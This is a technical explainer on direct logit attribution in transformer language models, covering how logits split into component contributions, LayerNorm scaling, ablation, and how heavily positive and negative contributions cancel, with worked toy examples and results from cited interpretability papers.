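# Cancelling contributions and dataset averaging when a language model's logits are explained as a sum of votes

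## How a logit is split into contributions from a model's parts

Direct logit attribution traces a language model's choice of next word back to the parts of the model that produced it. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what trained neural networks compute internally. The method works because in a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the score for a candidate word is a sum with one term for each part of the network. Many of these terms are large and have opposite signs, so they partly cancel. This makes it unclear what we can infer about a part from the size of its term, though people tend to read the terms as votes.

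### From text to scores

A language model takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It first computes a raw score for each token, the logit. A function known as the softmax then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of where the logits come from. At each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. This vector is 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that much of this research still uses. The residual stream starts as an embedding, a learned vector that represents the token at that position. Each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers then adds two vectors to it, first the output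 of a block of attention heads and then the output of a block of neurons (the MLP, or feed-forward block).

An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for the current token and each earlier one, multiplies the vectors at those positions by a fixed matrix, and adds the weighted sum of the results to the stream at the current position. A neuron uses only the vector at the current position. It takes the dot product of that vector with its input weights, applies a nonlinear function to get a number called its activation, and adds a fixed output vector, multiplied by the activation, to the stream.

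A component is any part whose output is added to the stream, and the split can be coarse or fine. GPT-2 small can be split into 24 blocks, or into 144 heads and 36,864 neurons. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) goes further and splits each head into its channels. A channel, like a neuron, is one number multiplying one fixed vector, so channels and neurons can be counted together.

The unembedding matrix follows the last layer and holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving aside one step for now, the logit of "Mary" is the dot product of the final residual vector with the unembedding vector of "Mary". This unembedding vector is the token's output direction, and the further the residual vector extends along it, the higher the token's logit.

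### The sum

Write $r$ for the final residual vector at the last position of the prompt, $x$ for the embedding it started from, and $o_c$ for the output of component $c$. Everything in $r$ got there by addition, so

$$r = x + \sum_c o_c$$

The model normalizes the sum $r$ before applying the unembedding. Without this step, the derivation would be almost complete, because the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts from $r$ the average of its coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $g$, and adds a learned bias. Llama 2 and many other models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the average and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates.

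Most of this does no damage to the sum. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so one can subtract from each $o_c$ its own average and get the same result. The gain is a fixed multiplier on each coordinate and can move over to the unembedding vector. The division is the awkward part, since $\sigma$ depends on the whole of $r$ and therefore on every component at once. The usual way round this is to run the model, write down the value that $\sigma$ took, and treat it as a constant. With $u_t$ for the unembedding vector of token $t$, $\odot$ for coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication and $b_t$ for whatever the biases add, the logit becomes

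$$z_t = \frac{x \cdot (g \odot u_t)}{\sigma} + \sum_c \frac{o_c \cdot (g \odot u_t)}{\sigma} + b_t$$

where, for a model with LayerNorm, $x$ and each $o_c$ have already had their averages subtracted. The term for component $c$ is its direct contribution to the logit of token $t$. Computing these terms is direct logit attribution.

Freezing $\sigma$ is exact for the prompt being explained. In that run, the model divided the total by a single value of $\sigma$, and dividing a sum by a number gives the same result as dividing each term by it and then adding. But the formula doesn't give the total the model would have produced with one of the terms missing, because $\sigma$ would then have been different.

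McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, fix the scale at its observed value in this way, and *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) follows the same convention. Others, such as Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, drop the normalization altogether. They study prompts where a user's instruction conflicts with the system's. They split each head's contribution by the token the head drew on, and look for heads through which the user's words add more to the next token's logit than the system's words do. Omitting $\sigma$ does little harm in comparisons like this, since it would divide both sides by the same number. Omitting the gain is riskier, because the gain weights some coordinates more than others and can change which side is larger, unless it is already folded into the unembedding.

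### Why a single logit has no zero point

Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the softmax's numerator and every term of its denominator by $e^{10}$, and these factors cancel. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits. A component that adds 4 to the logit of "Mary" may also add 4 to the logit of every other token, in which case its direct contribution does not change the prediction.

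One remedy is to subtract the logit of a chosen rival token. The resulting logit difference removes any shift common to both tokens. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) shows that the difference between two logits equals the difference between the two log probabilities, because the softmax denominator is the same for both tokens. A logit difference of 3.56, for example, means that the model gives one token about 35 times the probability of the other ($e^{3.56} \approx 35$). Replacing $u_t$ in the formula with $u_a - u_b$ gives a component's direct contribution to the logit difference between tokens $a$ and $b$.

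The alternative is to subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary, which gives a mean-centred logit. This replaces $u_t$ in the formula with $u_t - \bar{u}$, where $\bar{u}$ is the average unembedding vector. McGrath and colleagues centre their logits this way, as do Rushing and Nanda (2024) in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. Oskin builds the centring into the attribution formula itself.

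The two remedies capture different effects. A component that raises the logits of all first names equally does not change the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John", but it does contribute to the mean-centred logit of "Mary". Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) point out in *Summing Up The Facts* that earlier work that used only the difference between two names explained which name the model picks, but not why it answers with a name at all.

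### Mary and John

The earlier work, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), studied how GPT-2 small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. It can be solved by picking whichever of the two names appears only once.

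Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. Over 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small's logit for the right name exceeded its logit for the wrong one by 3.56 on average, and the right name came out ahead 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the right name was 49%, so about half the probability went to other continuations, which the logit difference ignores. These are 2022 results on a model that is tiny by current standards. The task remains a good running example because the circuit behind it is known in unusual detail. Among its parts are three heads in the model's later layers, the "name mover" heads, which attend strongly to "Mary" and push up the logit of the name they attend to. (There are also heads that write against the right name.)

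### A toy example, and the votes in it

A small invented model can illustrate the whole calculation. Its residual stream is two numbers wide, and its vocabulary consists of "Mary" and "John". The output direction of "Mary" is (1, 1) and that of "John" is (−1, 1). The model uses RMSNorm with a gain of 1, the embedding is zero, and four components write to the stream.

| Component | Output | Contribution to "Mary" | Contribution to "John" | Contribution to the difference |
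|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (6, 0) | +1.2 | −1.2 | +2.4 |
| Head B | (−3, 0) | −0.6 | +0.6 | −1.2 |
| Neuron C | (4, −4) | 0 | −1.6 | +1.6 |
| Neuron D | (0, 5) | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Total | (7, 1) | 1.6 | −1.2 | 2.8 |

The outputs add up to (7, 1), whose root mean square is $\sqrt{(49+1)/2} = 5$. Head A's contribution to "Mary" is the dot product of (6, 0) with (1, 1), divided by 5, which is 1.2. The same calculation gives the other entries. The final difference of 2.8 makes "Mary" about 16 times as likely as "John".

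In a vote-counting explanation of this prediction, head A and neuron C voted for "Mary" over "John", head B voted against, neuron D abstained, and "Mary" won by 2.8. The arithmetic is correct, but in the column for "Mary" alone, neuron D votes in favour and neuron C abstains. Neuron D raises both logits by the same amount, a pure shift that changes no probability.

Real models sometimes behave in a way that suits the language of votes. Chughtai and colleagues studied factual prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mostly in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. Some heads raised the logits of things connected with the Colosseum, including Italy and Rome. Others raised the logits of countries in general, including Italy and Spain, whatever the prompt's subject. "Italy" ended up with the highest logit because both groups raised it, although many of the components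 would not have singled it out alone.

### Taking a component out

Direct contributions are computed from a single unmodified run of the model. The other common way to find out what a component does is ablation, which means replacing its output and running the model again. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a set of reference prompts, and resample ablation with its output on another prompt. Wang and colleagues preferred mean ablation, arguing that zero is an arbitrary value and that later parts of the model may rely on a component's average output as if it were a constant.

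The total effect of ablating a component is the change in the output after everything downstream has recomputed. The direct effect is the change when every later component keeps its output from the original run, so that only the ablated component's own term changes. The indirect effect is the part of the total effect that passes through later components. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, describes a head's output as reaching the logits both directly and through everything the later layers compute from it. With $\sigma$ frozen, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

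McGrath and colleagues connect the two approaches by showing that if one zero-ablates a component while holding the later components and $\sigma$ fixed, the logit drops by exactly the component's direct contribution. Direct logit attribution therefore measures a component's direct effect and leaves out its indirect effect. Some components have only an indirect effect. In the Mary and John task, certain heads detect at the second "John" that the name is a repeat. They write to the stream at that position and not at the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word, so their direct contribution to the logit for "Mary" is zero. They affect that logit only through later heads.

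There remains the scale, which does not stay frozen when someone really removes a component. Take head A out of the toy model. By the table, the difference should fall from 2.8 to 0.4. But the final vector is now (1, 1), its root mean square is 1 instead of 5, and the difference comes out at 2.0. Dividing by a smaller number has inflated everything that was left. Rushing and Nanda give the general formula, for the case where no later head or neuron responds:

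$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right) z + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\, \Delta d$$

Here $z$ is the original logit, $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are the scales before and after the ablation, and $\Delta d$ is the change in the component's direct contribution with the scale frozen. The first term multiplies the entire logit, so a small change in scale can matter. If the scale shrinks by 2% and the logit is 15, the rescaling alone gives back about 0.3, which is a good part of what a head with a direct contribution of 0.5 would have taken away. (This is one source of self-repair, the tendency of a model to make up for some of what an ablation removes.)

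The toy model exaggerates the gap between a head's frozen-scale contribution and the effect of removing the head, because head A supplies most of the length of the final vector. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this gap in GPT-2 small. For each attention head, they computed the frozen-scale contribution to the correct next token's logit. They then subtracted the head's output from the final residual vector, recomputed the scale, and recorded how far the logit moved. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the contribution and the recomputed effect differed on average by 49% of the effect's typical size. The gap was zero in a version of the model fine-tuned to work with a constant in place of $\sigma$, so the normalization accounts for all of it.

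A 49% gap is large, and it is evidence against using a head's contribution to predict the effect of removing that head, even with every later component held fixed. But the gap may overstate the problem for logit differences. The formulas of Baroni and colleagues use uncentred logits, and the rescaling term grows with the logit, including any shift that all tokens share. Such a shift cancels when one logit is subtracted from another.

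## Gross and net contribution: how much of a logit cancels

In the toy model, head A and neuron C together raised the logit difference by 4.0 and head B lowered it by 1.2, leaving a total of 2.8. The total would have been the same if head A had contributed 2.8 and every other component nothing, so we have to add up the positive and negative terms separately to find out how much the components contributed before cancellation.

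Write $\kappa_c$ for the direct contribution of component $c$ to a logit or a logit difference. The positive mass $P$ is the sum of the positive terms, and the negative mass $M$ is the sum of the sizes of the negative terms. The net $N$ and the gross $G$ follow from these:

$$N = \sum_c \kappa_c = P - M, \qquad G = \sum_c |\kappa_c| = P + M$$

The cancellation ratio is the fraction of the gross that disappears in the addition:

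$$C = 1 - \frac{|N|}{G}$$

The ratio is 0 when all the terms have the same sign and 1 when they cancel completely. In the toy model the gross is 5.2, so the ratio is $1 - 2.8/5.2 = 0.46$. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses the same name and formula for a slightly different quantity, the cancellation of one component's effects across many prompts. In this report, the sum runs over the components behind a single prediction.

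A small net can come from small terms or from large ones that cancel. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, found a clear case of large terms cancelling in a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. One neuron in its first hidden layer was very active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the logit for 3. They split the neuron's contribution over the 16,384 paths that lead from it to the output. The paths to the logit for 3 turned out to be about as strong as those to the logits for 8 and 9, where the neuron's net contribution was large. For 3 they happened to cancel. (Liu and colleagues compute contributions from gradients and not by direct logit attribution, but the arithmetic of the sums is the same.)

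### Why a share of the logit can exceed 100%

Suppose two components contribute +8 and −7 to a logit. The net is 1, the gross is 15, and the cancellation ratio is 14/15, or about 0.93. If a component's share is its contribution divided by the net, the first component's share is 800% and the second's is −700%. These add up to 100%, but neither lies between 0% and 100%, as a part of a whole normally would. Dividing by the positive mass would give the first component 100%, and dividing by the gross would give it 53%.

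Now let the second component's contribution change from −7 to −7.9. The first component still contributes 8, but the net falls to 0.1, so its share of the logit jumps to 8,000%. If the second contribution then changes to −8.1, the net becomes −0.1 and the first component's share becomes −8,000%. That last shift of 0.2 makes the first component appear to count overwhelmingly against the token, although it still adds 8 to the logit. Its share of the gross falls only from 53% to 50% as the second contribution goes from −7 to −8.1.

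Cancellation also magnifies small errors. If every term may be off by a fraction $\varepsilon$, the net may be off by as much as $\varepsilon G$, which is a fraction $\varepsilon G/|N|$ of the net. With terms of +8 and −7, $G/|N|$ is 15, so 1% errors in the terms can add up to a 15% error in the net.

Shares above 100% occur in real models. Oskin splits the logit, and also the inputs of individual components, into contributions from earlier components. In one trace, a single neuron in the first layer supplies 218% of the net input to an attention channel in the seventh. In a trace from another model, one source supplies 431%.

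The problem compounds when a method repeatedly divides by the net. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) trace a logit back to the input tokens this way, passing each component's credit to earlier components in proportion to their signed terms. Two shares of 800% in a row would multiply the original credit by 64. To prevent this, they set a minimum size for the denominator, which keeps it away from zero when the terms cancel. According to Oskin, they found that a plain signed denominator made their ranking of components no better than chance. A single sum at the final layer avoids the compounding, though a small net still makes its shares unstable.

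### How much cancels in trained models

Oskin measured cancellation on a model trained for the purpose, which had the architecture of GPT-2 small without bias terms. Its neurons and 9,216 attention channels total 46,080 components. Counting whole heads instead of channels would change the numbers. Oskin took 115 predictions in which the model's top token had a probability of at least 0.3, and computed every component's direct contribution to that token's mean-centred logit. Oskin excluded the embedding's own term from the sum.

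Oskin then asked how many components it takes to make up 90% of a prediction. The answer depends heavily on which total the 90% refers to. For the net, one adds components from the most positive down until the running total reaches $0.9N$. For the positive mass, one adds them in the same order until the total reaches $0.9P$. For the gross, one adds their absolute values from the largest down until the total reaches $0.9G$.

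| Denominator | Components needed for 90% (median) | Share of all components |
|---|---|---|
| Net | 53 | 0.12% |
| Positive mass | 11,974 | 26% |
| Gross | 23,971 | 52% |

Every row uses the same predictions and contributions, so the roughly 450-fold difference in the count comes entirely from the choice of denominator.

The cause is heavy cancellation. On this model, the median opposing mass $M$ (the negative mass on the predicted token's logit) is 20 times the net $N$. If $M = 20N$, the positive mass is $P = 21N$ and the gross is $G = P + M = 41N$. Positive contributions then make up 51.2% of the gross and negative ones 48.8%. The cancellation ratio is $1 - N/G = 1 - 1/41 = 0.976$, so less than 3% of the gross contribution is left in the logit.

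Across eighteen models, the median opposing mass is 7 times the net. That gives $P = 8N$, $G = 15N$ and a ratio of 0.933, the same proportions as in the example with +8 and −7.

The body of Oskin's paper compares the opposing mass with the net, and the conversions above do the same. The abstract compares it with the mass "carrying" the prediction, which a reader could take to mean the positive mass. It cannot mean that, because a token with seven times as much negative as positive mass would have a strongly negative net. Four predictions that Oskin traces individually on the 46,080-component model have ratios of only 0.93 to 0.95, which corresponds to an opposing mass of 7 to 10 times the net. Four cases can't overturn a median over 115, but they would fit better if "twenty times" had been the gross over the net, which would make the ratio 0.95. Whether "twenty times" describes the opposing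 mass or the gross, well over nine-tenths of the gross cancels.

The eighteen models are the one just described, five variants of it with different kinds of neuron, and twelve trained by other groups. The gap between the two counts also appears in a selection of those twelve, so it is not specific to Oskin's training.

| Model | Components for 90% of the net | Components for 90% of the gross | Gross count ÷ net count |
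|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M parameters) | 81 | 21,390 | 264 |
| OPT (125M) | 31 | 3,291 | 106 |
| Gemma-3 (1B) | 208 | 66,695 | 321 |
| Llama-3.2 (3B) | 162 | 122,212 | 752 |
| Mistral (7B) | 330 | 194,783 | 590 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 191 | 210,394 | 1,102 |

None of these is large by 2026 standards. The counts also cover only confident predictions, and Oskin found that less confident predictions need more components.

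### Whether the net picks out the right components

Oskin prefers the net as the denominator because the net is what reaches the softmax, and this basic reason is a good one. Two components that contribute +5 and −5 leave the logit unchanged, so listing both makes an explanation longer without accounting for any more of the prediction. The net count is also fairly insensitive to the 90% threshold. In the five models where Oskin varied the threshold, raising it to 99% increased the count by only 16 to 25%.

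The other 46,027 components add up to only a tenth of the net, but many other sets of components also leave out a remainder that adds up to little. The small sum therefore doesn't show that these 53 components in particular produced the prediction while the rest cancelled among themselves.

The running total down Oskin's ranked list passes 90% of the net at component 53. It keeps rising through the remaining positive terms to about 2,100% of the net, then falls back to 100% as the negative terms are added. The 53 components counted are therefore all from the top of the positive list, and the negative terms affect the count only by lowering the net, which lowers the 90% threshold.

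Suppose eight components contribute +1 each to a logit and seven contribute −1 each. The net is 1, and any one of the eight positive components is enough to account for it, because whichever one we choose, the other fourteen cancel exactly. The sum therefore doesn't determine which of the eight is left uncancelled.

Real contributions differ in size, so the group at the top of Oskin's list reaches 90% of the net with the fewest components. But with $P = 21N$, those 53 components hold only about 4% of the positive mass. By a rough calculation from the medians, one could divide the positive mass into 23 separate groups, each worth 90% of the net, and the contributions outside any one group would nearly cancel. The count of 53 is therefore useful as the smallest number of components whose contributions add up to 90% of the net, but it doesn't show that those contributions are the ones that survive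 cancellation.

The net denominator can also fail. Oskin trained several copies of the model that differed only in random initialization and data order. In one copy, which trained successfully, four attention channels in an early layer wrote almost the same large vector at every position. These constants dominated the signed sum, so the net count fell to one or two components, although the copy's predictions were as confident as the others'. On a set of paired prompts, the net was negative 39% of the time. When Oskin subtracted each component's average output, the count returned to 94.

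Oskin responds to doubts about the ranked list by testing it with ablation. Removing the top 128 components at the position of the prediction changes the predicted token in nearly every case, while removing 128 random components changes it in at most 5% of cases. The median number of top components that must be removed to change the prediction is 13. The twelve outside models behave similarly, with medians between 8 and 64.

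This is strong evidence that the top-ranked components matter more than randomly chosen ones, but weaker evidence that they are the ones that survived the cancellation. A random 128 of the 46,080 components account on average for 0.3% of the net, so removing them should do little damage on arithmetic grounds alone. The top 53 account for 90%. If the positive mass is 21 times the net, removing any 4% of it should nearly eliminate the net, wherever that 4% falls in the ranking. In practice the logit falls by only about half of what the sum predicts, because the remaining components respond to the removal. A sharper control would remove a set from further down the list with the same total contribution as the top 53. If the prediction changed just as often, the top set would differ only in having fewer components.

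Some of Oskin's other results suggest that the claim is not exclusive. Oskin searched for small sets of components that could reproduce the predicted token with every other neuron and attention channel at that position set to zero. Where the search succeeded, the median set had eight members. The eight components with the largest contributions reproduced the token in only 7% of cases, and eight random ones never did. Oskin then repeated the search from a random starting set. In a fifth of the cases where both searches succeeded, the two sets had no members in common. More than one group of components can evidently produce the same token, at least when the opposing contributions have been set to zero.

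Another argument for using the net contribution is based on how removing components affects other tokens. Removing enough of a model will lower almost any logit, so Oskin also measured specificity, which is the drop in the predicted token's logit divided by the average absolute change in the other tokens' logits. Three ways of choosing which components to remove gave these results on the 46,080-component model.

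| Components ranked by | Top 4 removed | Top 16 removed | Top 64 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contribution | 3.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Absolute contribution | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Activation | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

Removing the top components in the signed ranking, which Oskin calls the net ranking, does the most targeted damage at every size. This is a good reason to keep the signs when looking for components that support a token. However, part of the advantage comes from the test itself, which scores rankings on lowering the token's logit. A ranking by absolute contribution includes large negative terms, and removing those tends to raise the logit.

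More importantly, the comparison doesn't help us choose between the net and the positive mass as a denominator. Both use the same ranked list, so the top 64 components and the specificity are the same under either. They differ only in where the list is cut off, at 53 components or at 11,974. The ablations show that ablating far fewer than 11,974 components can change a prediction, but not that the remaining positive components had no effect, or that only the top 53 offset the negative ones.

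### How much cancellation to expect by chance

A sum of many terms with unrelated signs cancels heavily, so a cancellation ratio of 0.976 is not by itself evidence that part of the model exists to offset the rest.

Suppose that each of $n$ components contributes either $+a$ or $-a$, with the sign decided by an independent toss of a fair coin. The gross is exactly $na$. The net is zero on average, and its typical size comes from the average of its square:

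$$\mathbb{E}[N^2] = \sum_c \mathbb{E}[\kappa_c^2] + \sum_{c \neq d} \mathbb{E}[\kappa_c \kappa_d] = na^2$$

The second sum is zero because two independent signs agree as often as they differ. The typical net is therefore $a\sqrt{n}$, and the typical cancellation ratio is

$$C \approx 1 - \frac{a\sqrt{n}}{na} = 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 100 terms this gives 0.90, and with 10,000 terms 0.99, because the gross contribution grows in proportion to $n$ while the net contribution grows only as its square root. A model split into enough parts will therefore show severe cancellation even if no part functions to oppose another.

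When the terms differ in size, the same derivation goes through with $n$ replaced by an effective number of terms,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_c |\kappa_c|\right)^2}{\sum_c \kappa_c^2}$$

This equals $n$ if all the terms are the same size and falls towards 1 as a few terms dominate. We should therefore expect less cancellation when the terms differ in size.

The reasoning so far applies to a token picked without regard to its logit. But the tokens in Oskin's sample are the ones the model predicted, so each had the largest of tens of thousands of logits. If the logits were independent draws from a normal distribution, the largest of 50,000 would lie about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean. The net for the predicted token would then be about $4.2\,a\sqrt{n}$, and the cancellation ratio about $1 - 4.2/\sqrt{n}$.

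The figures below are rough calculations made for this reference. They assume 50,000 independent logits and terms with independent signs and similar sizes (or an effective number of terms that corrects for unequal sizes). For a token picked at random, the opposing mass is the smaller of the two masses.

| Effective number of terms | Ratio, token picked at random | Opposing mass ÷ net | Ratio, predicted token | Opposing mass ÷ net |
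|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46,080 | 0.995 | 107 | 0.980 | 25 |
| 15,000 | 0.992 | 61 | 0.966 | 14 |
| 5,000 | 0.986 | 35 | 0.941 | 8 |

Oskin's figure of 20 for the 46,080-component model falls between the first two rows for a predicted token. The effective number for that model must be below 46,080, because 52% of the components make up 90% of the gross, whereas it would take 90% of them if they were all the same size. It is hard to tell from the counts alone how far below it is. Still, random signs and the selection of the largest logit would produce roughly the amount of cancellation that Oskin observed. So the large size of the opposing mass is not by itself evidence of a mechanism that opposes the prediction.

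The assumptions are certainly false in detail. Related tokens have related logits, so there are fewer than 50,000 independent competitors. This raises the expected cancellation, but only moderately, since the largest of even 1,000 independent logits would still lie 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Restricting the sample to predictions with a probability of at least 0.3 lowers the expected cancellation, because the logits of such tokens stand out further than those of typical top-ranked tokens. The components are not independent either, because training adjusts them together and later ones take the output of earlier ones as input. The table is therefore reliable for orders of magnitude but not precise enough to distinguish 14 from 25.

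Agreement with the baseline also doesn't show that every sign in the model is an accident. If a single head contributed $-0.5N$ to a logit with Oskin's median proportions, removing its term would make the logit 50% larger, a substantial effect, but would only lower the cancellation ratio from 0.976 to 0.963. Because a ratio computed over tens of thousands of terms changes so little in response to one important suppressing head, detecting such opposition takes a different test, such as Oskin's comparison of the negative mass with what shuffled signs would give.

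The median of 7 across the eighteen models is harder to match to the baseline. For 46,080 terms of equal size, the calculation gives 25, and most of the outside models have more than twice as many components, which should raise the figure. Their components seem to cancel less than equal-sized terms with random signs would. A few very large terms may dominate, making the effective number of terms small, or the components' contributions to the predicted token may have the same sign more often than chance would produce, as one would hope of a trained model. The cancellation ratio alone can't distinguish these explanations.

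OPT, which has by far the least cancellation of the twelve models, does fit the general pattern. It is the only one that uses ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero for any negative input. A neuron that outputs zero adds nothing to the gross, so OPT has fewer terms to cancel. In OPT, 3,291 of the 46,080 components make up 90% of the gross, compared with 21,390 in GPT-2, which has the same number of components.

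## How the size of a contribution depends on the unit, the target and the baseline

How much a component contributes depends on the choice of unit, target and baseline. Oskin got 46,080 components by splitting each attention head into 64 channels. Treating each head as one unit would have changed the gross and the cancellation ratio, but not the model's logits. The target is a quantity such as a single logit or a logit difference, and the baseline is the output that counts as contributing nothing.

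### Splitting a component into parts

Suppose a head attends to both "Mary" and "John" and contributes +0.2 to the logit difference between them. Its output from "Mary" contributes +3.1 and its output from "John" contributes −2.9. Counting these as two components instead of one raises the head's gross contribution, the sum of absolute values, from 0.2 to 6.0, while its net contribution stays at 0.2.

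In general, if a contribution $\kappa$ is the sum of parts $\kappa_i$, the triangle inequality gives

$$|\kappa| = \Big|\sum_i \kappa_i\Big| \le \sum_i |\kappa_i|$$

with equality only when no two parts have opposite signs. Splitting can therefore raise the gross but never lower it, and since the net stays put, the same holds for the cancellation ratio. If we treat the whole model as one component, the ratio is 0. In the other direction there is no limit, because one can write any output $o$ as $(o + v) + (-v)$ with $v$ as large as one likes. A gross contribution is only informative if the parts correspond to something the model computes.

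The tokens a head attends to are a natural way to divide it. Its output is a sum over positions, $o_h = \sum_k a_k v_k$, where $a_k$ is the attention weight on position $k$ and $v_k$ is the vector the head reads there, after multiplication by its fixed matrix. With the scale frozen, the head's direct contribution splits the same way:

$$\kappa_h = \sum_k \frac{a_k\, v_k \cdot (g \odot u_t)}{\sigma}$$

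Chughtai and colleagues introduced this extension of direct logit attribution in their study of factual recall in Pythia-2.8b. They used it to sort heads by whether the contribution to the right answer came from the subject of the prompt ("Michael Jordan") or from the relation ("plays the sport of"). They named a head after one source if that source supplied more than ten times as much as the other, averaged over prompts with the same relation, and called the remaining heads mixed. Of the ten heads with the largest contributions on each prompt, 37% were subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed, though they say the boundary is somewhat arbitrary.

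A mixed head in layer 22 contributes 1.427 to the mean-centred logit of "basketball" on the Michael Jordan prompt. Of this, 0.397 comes from the subject, 1.026 from the relation, and the small remainder from the prompt's opening "Fact:". The head also raises the logit of "games", and the table compares the two words. The table groups the subject with the opening tokens because the published figures for "games" include only the relation's part and the total.

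| | From the relation | From all other tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "basketball" | 1.026 | 0.401 | 1.427 |
| "games" | 1.082 | 0.272 | 1.354 |
| Difference | −0.056 | +0.129 | +0.073 |

For the logit of "basketball", the relation tokens and the other tokens both contribute positively, so splitting the head into these two parts leaves the gross unchanged. For the difference between "basketball" and "games", the relation tokens contribute slightly towards "games" and the other tokens towards "basketball", so splitting raises the gross from 0.073 to 0.185. Whether this head contains opposing parts depends on the target as well as the unit.

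The information at a source position may also have originated elsewhere. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, Chughtai and colleagues found a head that attended only to the relation but still promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. When they blocked attention from the relation tokens to the subject, the head promoted largely the same sports for every player. Earlier heads had evidently copied facts about the player onto the word "sport". They warn that longer prompts give models more opportunity to move information between tokens, which makes a split by source token less reliable.

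Later work has kept the formula but grouped its terms differently. Zeng and colleagues add up a head's terms over whole spans of the prompt. *Who is In Charge?* (2025), which studies conflicts between system and user instructions, keeps the positions separate but adds up the heads in each layer. The triangle inequality doesn't determine which grouping gives larger contributions, because neither subdivides the other. Suppose one head contributes +3 from "Mary" and −3 from "John", and a second head in the same layer contributes +1 and −1. The contributions are 0 and 0 when grouped by head, but +4 and −4 when grouped by position.

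The choice of unit also affects how many components are counted. When Oskin left heads whole instead of splitting them into channels, the number of components needed to make up 90% of the net fell from 53 to 24, and attention's share rose from 27% to 45%. Both counts use the same net and threshold. But a head may have many channels that are each too small to make the list, and their sum can be large enough. Merging them shortens the list and makes attention look more important, although the model is the same.

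Oskin prefers channels because one can count them together with neurons. However, nothing nonlinear happens between a head's 64 numbers and the fixed vectors they multiply, so one can rotate the numbers, rotate the vectors to match, and get different channels with exactly the same output. Neurons can't be mixed this way because of their activation function. Suppose a head has two channels with values 2 and 1, whose vectors add +1 and −1 to a logit per unit of value. The channels contribute +2 and −1, a gross of 3. After a 45-degree rotation they contribute +1 and 0, a gross of 1. The per-channel count therefore depends partly on which of many equivalent sets of weights training reached, while the per-head count doesn't. This is a reason to trust the per-head 24 more than the per-channel 53 as a fact about the model's computation, even though a whole head can hide contributions that oppose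 each other.

### Choosing what to explain

A single logit and a logit difference are both sums of direct contributions. A log-probability isn't, because of the softmax:

$$\log p_t = z_t - \log \sum_s e^{z_s}$$

We can still ask how a small change in a component's output affects it. Scale the output of component $c$ by $1 + \varepsilon$, with $\sigma$ and all later components fixed. Each logit $z_s$ then changes by $\varepsilon \kappa_{c,s}$, where $\kappa_{c,s}$ is the component's direct contribution to the logit of token $s$. The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_s$ is $e^{z_s} / \sum_r e^{z_r}$, which is just $p_s$. So to first order the change in $\log p_t$ is $\varepsilon$ times

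$$\kappa_{c,t} - \sum_s p_s\, \kappa_{c,s}$$

Each term is a component's contribution to the logit $z_t$ minus its probability-weighted average contribution over the vocabulary. The terms for all components, the embedding and the biases add up to $z_t - \sum_s p_s z_s$, which equals $\log p_t$ plus the entropy of the model's prediction. The terms therefore describe sensitivity to small changes and don't divide up the log-probability.

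An invented example shows how much contributions can differ between targets. The model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.50, "John" 0.02 and "the" 0.48, and four components write to their logits.

| Component | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | "Mary" minus "John" | Log-probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises both names | +2 | +2 | 0 | 0 | +0.96 |
| Raises everything | +2 | +2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
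| Lowers "John" | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 | +0.04 |
| Lowers "the" | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +0.96 |

Every component has a contribution of size 2 to one target or to some token's logit, and a contribution of zero to at least one target. The component that lowers "the" considerably affects the probability of "Mary", but it contributes zero to both the logit of "Mary" and the logit difference. Removing this component entirely would lower the log-probability by 1.40, which is more than the first-order figure of 0.96.

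Mean-centring the logit, as Oskin and Chughtai and colleagues do, removes the effect of the component that raises every token's logit. The component that lowers "the" still contributes almost nothing to the mean-centred logit of "Mary", because the average being subtracted is unweighted. In GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, lowering one rival's logit by 2 raises the mean-centred logit of "Mary" by 0.00004.

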